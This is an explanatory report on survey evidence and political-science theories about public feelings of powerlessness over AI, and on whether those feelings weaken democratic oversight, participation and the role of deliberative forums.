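# The Public's Sense of Powerlessness over AI and Its Effect on Democratic Oversight

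## What it means to feel powerless over AI, and how many people do

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people usually do, such as recognising faces or drafting letters. Employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices have adopted it within a few years, and governments are still working out how to regulate it. Pollsters in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have found that the public wants firmer rules but has little faith that it will get them.

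A sense of powerlessness over AI could weaken democratic oversight, because elected governments tend to act on a new technology when voters press them to. If people think pressing is useless, they may not bother. The companies that build AI would then settle the rules with whichever officials they deal with, and the feeling of powerlessness would be self-fulfilling. This outcome is far from certain, since people who feel ignored sometimes protest. Any answer depends on what "powerless" means, and the word covers several beliefs that a person can hold separately.

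### Efficacy, control, fatalism and resignation

Political scientists use the word "efficacy" for the belief that one can make a difference. Internal political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it competently. The American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys going back to 1948, measure it by whether respondents agree with statements such as "I consider myself well qualified to participate in politics." External political efficacy is the belief that government and other institutions respond to what citizens want. Respondents who agree with the statement "Public officials don't care much what people like me think" have low external efficacy. A lawyer who reads every AI bill but is sure that Congress listens only to donors has high internal and low external efficacy.

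Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about a result. Surveys typically ask how confident respondents are that people like them, working together, could change what the government does about some problem. Hardly anyone can reasonably expect a single letter to change a large AI company's plans, but a member of a trade union may still think that the union could.

Perceived control over AI is how much say people think they have over whether and how AI is used in their own lives. Surveys usually ask people directly how much control they have. This belief need not be political. For example, someone who has switched off every AI feature on their phone may report a good deal of control and have no opinion about Congress.

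Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Climate researchers test for it by asking whether people agree that it is already too late to do anything about climate change, and a pollster could ask whether AI will replace most workers no matter what governments decide. Fatalism is a much stronger belief than low efficacy, because people who have no influence themselves may still be sure that a president or the heads of a few companies could change course.

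Resignation is accepting an unwanted outcome because one feels unable to prevent it. Measuring it takes two questions. Researchers on online privacy have asked people whether they would like control over what companies learn about them, and whether they have come to accept that they have little. Only people who say yes to both count as resigned. Someone who feels powerless over AI and is furious about it is not resigned, but pollsters who ask only about powerlessness cannot distinguish that person from someone who is.

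### Oversight, forums and influence

Democratic oversight covers the ways citizens and their representatives set limits on AI and hold its makers and users to account, through elections, laws, regulators, courts, consultations and protest. A single plaintiff can start a court case, but a protest needs many people. A sense of powerlessness that kept most people from taking part would therefore damage some forms of oversight more than others. Official consultations, in which a government publishes its plans and invites comments, seem especially vulnerable because they depend on people writing in. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, starts from the idea that democratic government is a dialogue between the state and its people.

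A deliberative forum is an organised event in which members of the public learn about an issue, hear from experts and discuss it before giving their conclusions. Ordinary polls, by contrast, collect the opinions people already have, and public meetings collect the opinions of those who turn up.

A mini-public is a forum whose organisers choose the members by lot or quota so that the group resembles the population. Citizens' juries have a dozen or two members. Citizens' assemblies often have around a hundred, who meet over several weekends. Deliberative polls bring together several hundred people and survey them before and after the discussion. Choosing by lot matters a good deal for people who feel powerless, since they are unlikely to volunteer, though they can also decline the invitation.

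Policy influence is the difference between what the authorities did after a forum and what they would have done without it. If a minister accepts a recommendation that was already in the draft bill, the forum has had no influence on that point, even if the minister thanks its members. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forum, so researchers infer it from earlier drafts, timing and what officials later tell them.

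### Control over AI in one's own life

The fullest American figures on perceived control come from *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center between 9 and 15 June 2025. Pew asked people how much control they thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". Just 4% answered a great deal, 9% quite a bit, 30% some, 40% not too much and 17% none, so 57% of US adults think they have little or no control. When Pew offered a choice between two statements, 61% picked "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure.

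Pew had also asked both questions in August 2024. The share who felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives was 59% then, and the small change since is within what one would expect from sampling. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61%, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%.

People who say they have little control over AI in their lives may mean that one person cannot do much about the software an employer or a bank chooses to run, and may not be expressing a political grievance. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* supports this reading, because few of the AI experts Pew surveyed claimed much control either, despite having better access to the technology and its makers than almost anyone. A parent who cannot stop a school from marking essays by machine has lost control in this sense. Pew's question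 does not measure whether that parent thinks a letter to a legislator would help.

The word "control" is a further problem because people also use it to mean human control over the machines. In the same June survey, Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason. Of the 1,515 asked, 17% mentioned human control, and they split about evenly between a fear that AI would take over and a more general sense that nobody controls it. A person could worry that humanity is losing control of AI and still have great confidence in their own vote.

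### Confidence in government and the demand for rules

Pew came closer to measuring external efficacy with a question about government. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The survey also found that 59% lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

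The government figure rose slowly because large shifts in the two parties partly offset each other. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the share without confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans and their leaners it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the administration of the day. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar swap on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but by August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Feelings that change with an election are weak evidence of a lasting sense of powerlessness. Still, about six in ten Republicans had no confidence in a government run by their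 own party.

Confidence in government also differs from external efficacy, the belief that government responds to the public. Pew's question is about whether the government can do the job well. A respondent who thinks officials listen to the public but don't understand AI would report low confidence, and so would one who thinks officials are competent but serve other interests. Only the second respondent has low external efficacy.

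Public demand for AI rules is steadier than public confidence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports two 2026 surveys that asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March, 65% of 1,330 adults answered "too little", and between 16 June and 19 July, 68% of 1,320 did. Only 8% said "too much" each time. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the average shift towards "too little" was 3.4 points, but the margin of error just includes zero, so it is safest to call this no change.

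Majorities in both parties took this view in the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The figure for independents is less reliable. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's release on the spring survey, gives 72%, but the later tables give 61% for the same survey, based on a group of only 162 people that includes those who named no party. According to the release, 43% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive still thought the government had done too little.

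In the spring Annenberg asked who should lead on regulating AI. About half (52%) chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Not knowing which government should act is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to press for rules, however powerful they feel.

Opposition to new data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs) in the respondent's own area did rise between the two Annenberg surveys, from 49% to 61%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes protests in dozens of states over the same period, and pauses on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas. A public body can refuse a data centre, so people who oppose one may have a clearer way to act than people who are uneasy about AI in general. That is a guess, since Annenberg did not ask people whether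 they expected to succeed.

The most recent of these polls comes from AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of the poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Some 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

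That last number bears more directly on oversight than most of the others, because elections are the form of oversight that nearly every adult can take part in. A voter who wants AI under human control but trusts neither party with it has no party to support on the issue. But AP-NORC asked how the parties would likely perform, and someone who trusts neither might still think that a strong enough public outcry would force either of them to act.

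### Britain and other countries

The best evidence from outside the United States is a British survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to survey 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The sample came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits at random, and 62% of those invited took part, which is high for a modern poll. Half did not feel that their views and values were represented in current decisions about AI and how it affects their lives, while 27% did. The share who did not feel represented rose with age, from 40% of those aged 18 to 24 to 57% of those aged 65 to 74.

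This is much closer to external efficacy than anything in the American polls so far, because it concerns decisions and who gets heard in them. But it sets a rather low bar, since people can feel represented without having had any say if those in charge happen to agree with them.

The British respondents wanted rules as much as the Americans did. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in the 2022/23 survey, and 65% chose a procedure for appealing against decisions made by AI. Most (88%) thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. The institute also asked which uses of AI people had heard of. Nine in ten knew about facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% of AI that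 predicts whether someone will repay a loan. This casts some doubt on every question about perceived control, since someone who doesn't know that AI assessed their benefits claim may feel fully in control.

By the end of 2025, 84% of British respondents to another Ada Lovelace poll feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies first when regulating AI, and 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In the focus groups behind *UK Compass*, a report that also drew on a survey of 2,774 UK adults, a former teacher from Lancashire named Diane voiced a similar suspicion: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

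Official statistics are of little help in measuring how many people feel powerless over AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,510 adults in June 2026 and published figures on AI's benefits, its risks and the tasks people would trust it with (ONS, 2026). The share who see more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38%. The bulletin does not cover control or influence over AI.

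There is less evidence from outside these two countries. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of existing surveys published by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, found low to middling trust in the companies and often not much more in governments. It also found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons are, so the feeling of powerlessness seen in American polls may not be equally common there. Most international work concerns what people want rather than whether they expect to get it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, used an experiment in seven countries to test which kinds of AI regulation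 people prefer.

### Asking people whether they have a say

Verasight surveyed 1,000 US adults on its own account between 13 and 18 May 2026 and published the results in *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). It asked to what extent people felt they "have a say in how artificial intelligence is developed and regulated", and named both companies and government as the deciders. In response, 48.7% said not at all, 29.7% not much, 14.4% somewhat and 7.1% very much, so 78.4% felt they had little or no say.

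This is much bleaker than Pew's 57%, and the difference is greatest at the extreme. Only 17% of Pew's respondents felt they had no control over AI in their own lives, whereas nearly half of Verasight's felt they had no say at all in its development and regulation. The exact size of the gap means little, because the surveys used different scales and Verasight's sample was a fifth the size of Pew's, with part of it recruited by online targeting instead of random selection. But the direction makes sense, since people can decline to use a chatbot but can't opt out of the rules that their government and a handful of companies settle on.

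Verasight's question combines companies and government, but Americans could reasonably feel powerless over AI companies and still think they can influence Congress. Verasight's AI results also include no matching figure for taxes or health care, so it is unclear how much of the 78% reflects feelings about AI and how much reflects feelings about politics in general. If nearly as many Americans feel they have no say over the federal budget, the 78% is little evidence of a problem specific to AI, and remedies aimed at AI alone would miss the cause.

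The Verasight and Ada Lovelace questions don't cover acting with others. They concern only whether people have a say or feel represented now. Someone who answers no might believe that a large enough campaign would change that within a year, or that nothing ever will. The first person has low external efficacy but high collective efficacy, roughly like people who join protest movements, while the second is a fatalist. Verasight's 78% includes both, and the survey doesn't show the proportions.

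## Four views of what this feeling does to democratic oversight

Nearly four in five Americans in Verasight's survey felt they had little or no say over AI, but scholars disagree about whether this feeling damages oversight. Political scientists in one long tradition think it does, because people who expect nothing from politics stay out of it. Some online privacy researchers reply that such people understand their situation correctly and need more power rather than more confidence. Other political scientists doubt that good government requires most citizens to feel influential. Advocates of deliberative forums think these forums can give ordinary people both competence and a real say. Few of these scholars were writing about AI, so their arguments need some adapting.

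### People who expect nothing stay at home

The idea of political efficacy comes from Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller, who worked on early University of Michigan election surveys. *Political Efficacy* (Arzheimer, 2008) gives their 1954 definition: a sense that one person's political acts can affect politics, so that civic duties are worth the trouble. In 1952, the Michigan group had begun asking Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does." Verasight's question about having a say in AI closely resembles that statement.

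Campbell's group wanted to explain why richer and better-educated people vote more. They assumed that such people correctly believe they have more influence, and that people who believe they have influence are more likely to take part. Countless election studies have since confirmed the pattern, according to Arzheimer, and a sense of efficacy also predicts who joins marches, sit-ins and boycotts. If the same holds for AI, the people who stop speaking up will mostly be those with the least money and education. Officials drafting rules on automated welfare decisions would then hear from software vendors and trade associations, but seldom from claimants.

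The psychologist Albert Bandura, in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982), described how this might work. He argued that what people and groups believe they can do affects what they attempt, how hard they try and how soon they give up. He thought a group's doubts about itself did more harm than outside obstacles. Members of a confident group look for a way round an obstacle, but people who are sure they will fail stop trying even when a joint effort would succeed, and the influence they could have had passes to those who keep trying.

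Bandura listed several conditions that make groups feel powerless, and AI seems to meet all of them. People depend on technologies that they neither understand nor expect to influence, so they grudgingly leave the decisions to technical specialists and public officials. Layers of bureaucracy make it hard to tell who is responsible. Results take so long to appear that campaigners get discouraged. Events in one country can affect people elsewhere who have no direct way to respond. A clerk in Leeds whose employer installs an American company's software, for example, faces most of these problems.

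Bandura thought the evidence was against the idea that hopelessness eventually leads to protest. In the research he reviewed, people who protested tended to be better educated than those who didn't and surer of their ability to influence events. The most forceful protesters had usually already had some success in improving their position. In many countries university students led political movements, while the poorest seldom did.

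Bandura also observed that Americans were losing faith in their ability to solve social problems even as narrow interest groups flourished. He attributed this to the groups' skill at blocking one another. Officials faced many rival demands and solved little, which discouraged the public further. He added that diverse factions unite more easily to stop something than to change something. Opposition to local data centres may be an example, since neighbours who disagree about nearly everything else about AI can still agree to oppose one.

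Cause and effect are hard to separate in this tradition's research. Campbell's group conceded that better-off people were right to feel influential. If so, poorer people may stay out of politics because they have less influence, and their sense of powerlessness could be a by-product. Taking part may also make people feel influential, which would produce the same pattern in a survey. Bandura himself complained that much of the research on activists relied on global measures of efficacy that mixed different things together.

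### The feeling may be accurate

Bandura distinguished two reasons people give up. Some doubt that they can do what is required, while others are sure of their abilities but expect an unresponsive or biased system to ignore what they do. Training may be enough for someone who doubts they can write a good letter, but it will not help someone whose letters go to an office that never opens them.

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe "digital resignation", their term for resignation over personal data, as a rational response to consumer surveillance. They also argue that routine corporate practices encourage this sense of helplessness.

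The idea of resignation began as a reply to marketers' claim that people who hand over their data have weighed the pros and cons and accepted a fair trade. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper argued that many of these people think the trade is unfair and assume they have already lost control. They also found that the people who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which casts doubt on the view that resignation is a misunderstanding that education would clear up.

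Some of the practices are familiar to internet users. Turow and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that a person who read every privacy policy they came across would spend 25 days a year doing it. Some of the lawyers who write these policies have admitted to Turow that they do not design them for ordinary people to understand. Draper described a subtler practice in an interview, Policy & Internet's *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*. Companies let users choose who sees a photo but give them little control over information about who liked or reposted it. She argued that such settings create an illusion of control and make any unwanted exposure look like the user's own fault. Draper left open whether companies do this deliberately, but she cited two anthropologists, Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who had described cultivating resignation as a strategy for discouraging collective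 action.

Skipping privacy settings is rational in a narrow sense, because an hour spent on them gains one person very little privacy. But a million people who all skip them may not be doing the best they can, because together they might get a law passed. Draper accepts this. She told the interviewer that feeling powerless can discourage collective as well as individual action, the same danger that worried Bandura. She and Turow differ from the efficacy tradition over the remedy. If the feeling comes from real conditions, a campaign to raise people's confidence would leave the cause in place and might mislead them.

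Their preferred remedy is to change the conditions. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), which Draper co-wrote, proposed that clicking a consent button should no longer entitle a company to collect anyone's data. Advertisers could still place advertisements according to setting, such as on a website about cars, but they could not keep a history of who had visited. People would get this protection without having to understand the technology. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that no employer may reject an applicant by software alone, rather than a notice that software will read applicants' forms.

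But lawmakers have to pass such a rule, and a resigned public may not demand it. The theory includes little about how to get from resignation to legislation. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation in policymaking* (Kokas, 2024) extends the idea from users to policymaking, using weak American rules on data going to China as its case. This makes the gap look wider, because if lawmakers can be resigned too, the public cannot simply wait for them to act.

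The theory fits AI well in that people often have no choice at all about an employer's or a welfare office's AI, whereas website users at least get a button to click. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, makes this point in *Artificial Power* (2025), which says that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". So the belief that one has no control is probably more accurate for AI than for privacy. But the theory fits badly where people don't know that AI is being used, because they can't be resigned to something they have never heard of. Few of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents knew about AI in the benefits system.

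### Is AI inevitable?

Several critics have applied similar reasoning to the way the AI industry talks about the future. The AI Now Institute argues that accepting the industry's current path as inevitable would disenfranchise large sections of the public, and it identifies four narratives that make the path seem inevitable. These are that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for machines that can do most of what people can, is coming soon; that companies have invested too much for anyone to stop; that America is in a race with China; and that regulation is the enemy of innovation.

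The linguist Emily Bender made the accusation more bluntly on a podcast in May 2025, calling the industry's story of inevitability "a bid to steal our agency" (quoted in Humbert, *AI is not inevitable*). An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that if AI's pace is already fixed, politics becomes "merely a performance", because nobody has anything left to decide. Others stress how much is still undecided. *The AI Paradox* (2026), an essay introducing a book of the same name, describes AI as a set of systems that people create, deploy and govern, and therefore as a matter of choice. Schneier on Security's *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) adds that executives, politicians and citizens faced similar choices when social media arrived and made the wrong ones.

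The AI Now Institute thinks that AI often fails, but says its warning holds whether or not the technology works. The large gains in AI capability since 2025 therefore don't prove the critics wrong, though people could easily mistake them for proof. A city council can still forbid its police to use a very capable facial recognition system. The critics' argument depends on governments being able to refuse or redirect particular uses. This is easier to believe about facial recognition than about the pace of research worldwide, where one country's refusal may simply move the work to another.

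Draper and Turow say that the feeling of powerlessness is accurate, while the critics say that the belief in inevitability is false. Both can be right, because low efficacy and fatalism are separate beliefs. Hardly anyone can change AI's course alone, but a single successful law would show that somebody can change it.

It is hard to campaign on both points at once, though. Bandura ended his article by warning against "litanies of powerlessness" that teach people to believe they have no influence, and a thorough account of how a few companies dominate AI could have that effect. The AI Now Institute seems to be aware of the risk, since it calls the industry's power inflated and points to the court ruling that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Reading speeches and advertisements can't settle whether the industry's own talk makes people more fatalistic. That would take an experiment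 in which some people see the claim that AI is inevitable, others see something else, and researchers compare their beliefs or behaviour afterwards.

### Oversight without mass participation

Much of this assumes that citizens would take part if they thought it worthwhile. In *Stealth Democracy*, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) think that most would not. They ran a national survey in the United States in 1998 and held focus groups around the country, and concluded that most people do not want to make political decisions, offer much advice to those who do, or learn the details. People often have vague views on policy but very clear views on process, and they most dislike decision-makers who use their position to benefit themselves.

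*Stealth Democracy* takes its title from stealth aircraft, which everybody knows exist but radar rarely detects. On this account, people want accountability to be available on the rare occasions when they care, and out of sight the rest of the time. About two-thirds of Americans wanted ordinary people to have more influence at the expense of elected officials, yet according to the book, Americans preferred not to be much involved themselves. The wish for accountability that stays out of sight would explain both findings. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think Americans wanted a check on selfish politicians, and ordinary people were the most obvious one available.

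If this is right, Verasight's 78% is less alarming than it looks. People also have no say in how engineers certify aircraft, and few worry about it. The British polls on AI fit the theory rather well, too. The large majority who feared that the government would favour its technology partners were worried about self-serving decision-makers, and the equally large majority who supported an independent regulator wanted someone neutral to decide. These results don't prove the theory, because people who wanted to take part could have given the same answers.

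The delegation that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe requires trust. Arzheimer notes that some theorists of democracy fear that too much participation would overload the political system. They think democracy is most stable when citizens have low internal and high external efficacy, meaning that people leave the details to others and are confident that those others will respond. The British and American polls on representation and confidence in government suggest that people lack this confidence when it comes to AI.

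Bandura used the term "proxy control" for relying on others to act on one's behalf. He recognised that it spares people the work and worry of deciding, but thought it also left them with a fragile security that depended on the competence and favour of others, and with fewer chances to learn to act for themselves.

Even a stealth democracy, in which accountability is supposed to appear when people want it, needs somebody to demand it. Fatalists have no reason to, because they don't believe it will work. Defenders of delegation can answer that a journalist, a trade union or one plaintiff with a good lawyer may be enough to expose a harmful system. This is probably their best argument where courts and regulators are concerned, but it is less convincing for elections and new laws, which depend on how many people take part.

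Another argument against worrying about powerlessness is that it can be useful, because distrustful people protest and demand rules. Bandura partly supports this. He expected people who feel capable, but whose surroundings do not respond, to become resentful and try to change the system together. He expected apathy from people who doubt themselves and see nobody else succeeding either. In an article from the University of Cambridge, the technology researcher Gina Neff points to protest about AI, including campaigns against facial recognition in public places and demands for more openness about bias in hiring software. But on Bandura's account the people behind those campaigns are distrustful and confident, so we could learn little from their success about people who are distrustful and hopeless.

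The demand for rules seems to survive resignation more easily. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* found that 74% of Americans in 2022 met Turow and colleagues' definition of being resigned to what marketers learn about them, up from 58% in 2015. In the 2022 survey, 79% also called it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. At least 53% must therefore have been resigned and still wanted Congress to act. However, telling a pollster that something is urgent takes almost no effort, and officials may give such answers little weight.

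### Giving citizens a forum

Advocates of deliberative forums share the efficacy tradition's concern, but they have more faith in new institutions than in persuading people to use the old ones. *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023) sets out their case that involving more citizens in the decisions that directly concern them should make policy better informed and more legitimate, and the political system more inclusive. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore are among the best-known advocates. Fishkin and others want governments to make such forums a permanent part of politics instead of an occasional experiment.

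Sceptics have long argued that politics is too complicated for most people. Much of the early research on forums was an attempt to answer them, either by surveying participants before and after or by recording and analysing their discussions. Jacquet and colleagues, citing a 2017 review by Nicole Curato, John Dryzek and others, report that the results allowed optimistic conclusions about many citizens' competence. Given time, information and people to discuss them with, ordinary people seem to cope with difficult subjects and are willing to change their minds.

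Forums are attractive for AI because in principle they address both of Bandura's reasons for giving up. People who doubt that they understand AI get several days with experts, and people who doubt that anyone is listening get a body whose conclusions the government has promised to consider. A mini-public might even satisfy some of those who want stealth democracy, because its members serve briefly and hold no office they could exploit. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse themselves are unpersuaded. They list deliberative polls and similar bodies among the reforms that well-meaning elites wrongly expect people to embrace, and they think that arguing face to face with opponents exposes people to the conflict that puts them off politics. They accept that taking part can do good when people recognise that society is diverse and that democratic decisions are frustrating, and a careful organiser might encourage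 that attitude.

A more damaging objection comes from people who want citizens to have more power. Politicians choose the topic, the timing and what to do with the answer, so they can use a forum to legitimise a decision they have already made. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein arranged types of participation on an eight-step scale, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Jacquet and colleagues describe participation on the lower steps as an illusion that decision-makers organise. Such a forum could make things worse, because the government could claim to have consulted the public, and participants who saw their work ignored would have fresh evidence that nobody listens.

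Some theorists would give forums real authority by letting assemblies of citizens chosen by lot make laws. Cristina Lafont objects that this would bypass debate among the many people a decision affects. Someone who felt powerless under a parliament could feel at least as powerless under an assembly of a hundred strangers they had no chance to vote against. Advocates therefore have to give forums enough influence to matter while leaving the final decision with people voters can remove. Most existing forums try to do this by making recommendations. In several American states, for example, panels of citizens review the arguments for and against ballot measures and report to other voters, who then decide.

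Jacquet and colleagues acknowledge that many of the scholars who study forums are also among their keenest supporters, and that the field has tended to dwell on successes. Researchers know a good deal about what happens inside a forum but much less about its later effects on policy and on people who didn't take part.

### Facts that would decide between them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, beginning with whether low efficacy causes people to withdraw or merely accompanies withdrawal. The efficacy tradition depends on it being a cause. If researchers could raise people's confidence, change nothing else, and see them take part more, that would support Campbell's group and Bandura. It would count against Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who expect most people to avoid politics even in the best of circumstances. A survey taken only once can't show whether low efficacy is a cause, so the useful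 studies are experiments and surveys that follow the same people over several years.

A general finding might not apply to AI, however. People could feel powerless over AI and still vote and protest as before, perhaps because they think of AI as a consumer product or because they have other reasons to be active. The useful test is to compare people who care equally about AI but differ in whether they feel they have a say over it. If those who feel powerless sign as many petitions and write to as many legislators, the case for worrying is weak. If they do more of both, distrust may be helping oversight.

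Participants who leave a forum understanding AI better, but just as sure that ministers will ignore them, have gained only internal efficacy. For Draper and Turow, even a rise in external efficacy would be welcome only if participants were right to feel more influential. So for anyone who suspects window-dressing, the most important of these questions is whether forums affect policy. A forum that left its members feeling influential without changing the government's plans would confirm the critics' fears, even if those members praised it.

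Finally, a citizens' assembly of a hundred people in a country of 60 million involves only one resident in 600,000. Even a large and lasting change in those hundred would not measurably improve national oversight unless other people heard about the assembly, believed its members were like them, and changed their own behaviour as a result.

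## Whether people who feel powerless take less part in politics

Campbell's group and Bandura expected people who feel able to influence politics to take more part in it. Research in more than two dozen countries has since found that people who feel powerless do take less part on average, though the difference is modest. It is much harder to establish whether feeling powerless is the cause.

### How strong the link is

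Oser and colleagues (2022) pooled much of this research in a meta-analysis, *How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation*. It combines 48 studies of 51,860 people in 28 countries, based on surveys from 2000 to 2016. From these, they took 184 estimates of how closely efficacy is related to participation. They found no clear difference in the strength of the link between offline participation and online activity such as signing a petition on a website, which critics had dismissed as "clicktivism".

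Researchers usually report the strength of a link like this as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. In the 14 datasets that reported simple correlations, the average was 0.38 for offline participation and about 0.35 for online. Most of the 48 studies also reported estimates that held constant other factors, such as education or interest in politics. Oser and colleagues pooled these estimates and got about 0.15 offline and slightly less online.

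If efficacy and activity were unrelated, then among 1,000 people, about 250 of the 500 with the highest efficacy would also be among the 500 most active. With a correlation of 0.15 the number would be about 275, and with 0.38 about 310, assuming both scores follow a bell curve. Even at the higher correlation, nearly 200 of the people who feel more influential would be in the less active half, and as many who feel less influential would be in the more active half.

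The simple correlation overstates the effect of efficacy on participation, because well-educated people tend both to feel influential and to take part. The adjusted figure may be too low. Feeling competent may lead people to follow the news more closely, in which case holding interest in politics constant removes part of the effect.

Results also varied widely around the average. Oser and colleagues estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.11 to 0.38, and one estimate for online participation among students in Hong Kong was −0.16. Only seven of the 48 studies drew random samples, while ten used university students. There were modest signs that weak results for offline participation had gone unpublished. The link with offline participation was also weaker in countries with cleaner elections, freer speech and stronger civil society, although this appeared only in the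 larger set of estimates. If this pattern is real, low efficacy does less harm to participation in established democracies, perhaps because parties and associations there draw in people who would not have joined on their own.

### Feeling capable matters more than feeling heard

Decades of research have linked offline participation more closely to internal efficacy than to external efficacy. In a typical study, *Of Attitudes and Engagement*, Gastil and Xenos (2010) surveyed 2,872 people around Seattle in 2004, most of whom had reported for jury service. After controlling for age, education, partisanship and political knowledge, they found that political activity, such as attending rallies or volunteering for a cause, had a correlation of 0.33 with internal efficacy and 0.13 with external efficacy. The gap was wider for talking about politics (0.44 against 0.13) and narrower for voting (0.13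 against 0.07), which the researchers checked against official records. *Powerless in the digital age?*, a review of 193 studies, reports that digital media use is also more closely linked to internal than to external efficacy.

A likely reason is that low external efficacy can push people in opposite directions. Šerek, Machackova and Macek (2017), in *The chicken or egg question of adolescents' political involvement*, note that people who think the system is unresponsive may become passive or may look for other ways to take part. High external efficacy can also work both ways, since people who are sure that officials listen may be happy to leave things to them, as the citizens in *Stealth Democracy* would like to. These tendencies partly cancel out in an average. Low internal efficacy only discourages participation, because someone who thinks he would make a fool of himself at a council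 meeting has a reason to stay at home whatever he thinks of the council.

Verasight's question about having a say in AI resembles a standard item on external efficacy, so the 78% who felt they had little or no say reported the kind of powerlessness that predicts political behaviour less well. The share of Americans who feel incompetent to argue about AI might matter more, but Verasight's question doesn't measure it.

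### Does the feeling come first?

Surveys typically ask people how they feel today and what they did over the past year, so researchers use present beliefs to explain past behaviour. Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action*, identify this as a persistent problem in research on protest. For example, a woman might join a campaign against a rent increase in the spring, win, and tell an interviewer in the autumn that ordinary people can make a difference. Her answer would count as evidence that believing this leads people to act, even though she acted first.

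A panel study interviews the same people at least twice to test whether feeling able to influence politics leads people to take part, or the other way round. Researchers take people who were equally active at the first interview and check whether those who felt more able to influence politics then had become more active by the second. They also take people who felt equally able at the first interview and check whether the more active ones came to feel more able by the second. If only the first comparison shows a difference, the feeling probably comes before the activity.

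The method is still weaker than an experiment. A teenager about to start university may feel politically capable now and join protests next year, but might have joined them without that feeling. Another problem is that some people are more political than others all their lives. *Does Political Trust Foster or Hinder Volunteering?*, a British study, uses a newer technique that separates these lasting differences between people from changes within one person. The technique needs at least three interviews with each person, and several of the best-known panels on efficacy have only two.

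In the classic panel study, published in 1985, Steven Finkel found that adults with higher internal efficacy (confidence in their own ability to take part in politics) or external efficacy (belief that the political system responds to people like them) were more likely to vote and campaign later. Taking part then raised their external efficacy but not their internal efficacy. The effects were small. In 1992, Stenner-Day and Fischle found nearly the reverse in Australian data from 1984, where conventional participation raised internal efficacy but not external efficacy.

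Gastil and Xenos interviewed their Seattle respondents again after the November 2004 elections. People who had started with higher internal efficacy had become slightly more politically active. Someone who started one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) ended up 0.07 standard deviations more active than an otherwise similar person. External efficacy had no effect on political activity, and in their fullest model neither kind of efficacy had a clear effect on voting. Political activity did not raise internal efficacy, but talking about politics and following the news did.

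Gastil and Xenos found that politically active people lost external efficacy, which counts against the hope that participation cures powerlessness. They suggest that political engagement may both depend on and reinforce some scepticism about institutions. The election result is another possible explanation, because King County, where they did the research, voted heavily for John Kerry, and the people who had worked hardest for him had just seen him lose.

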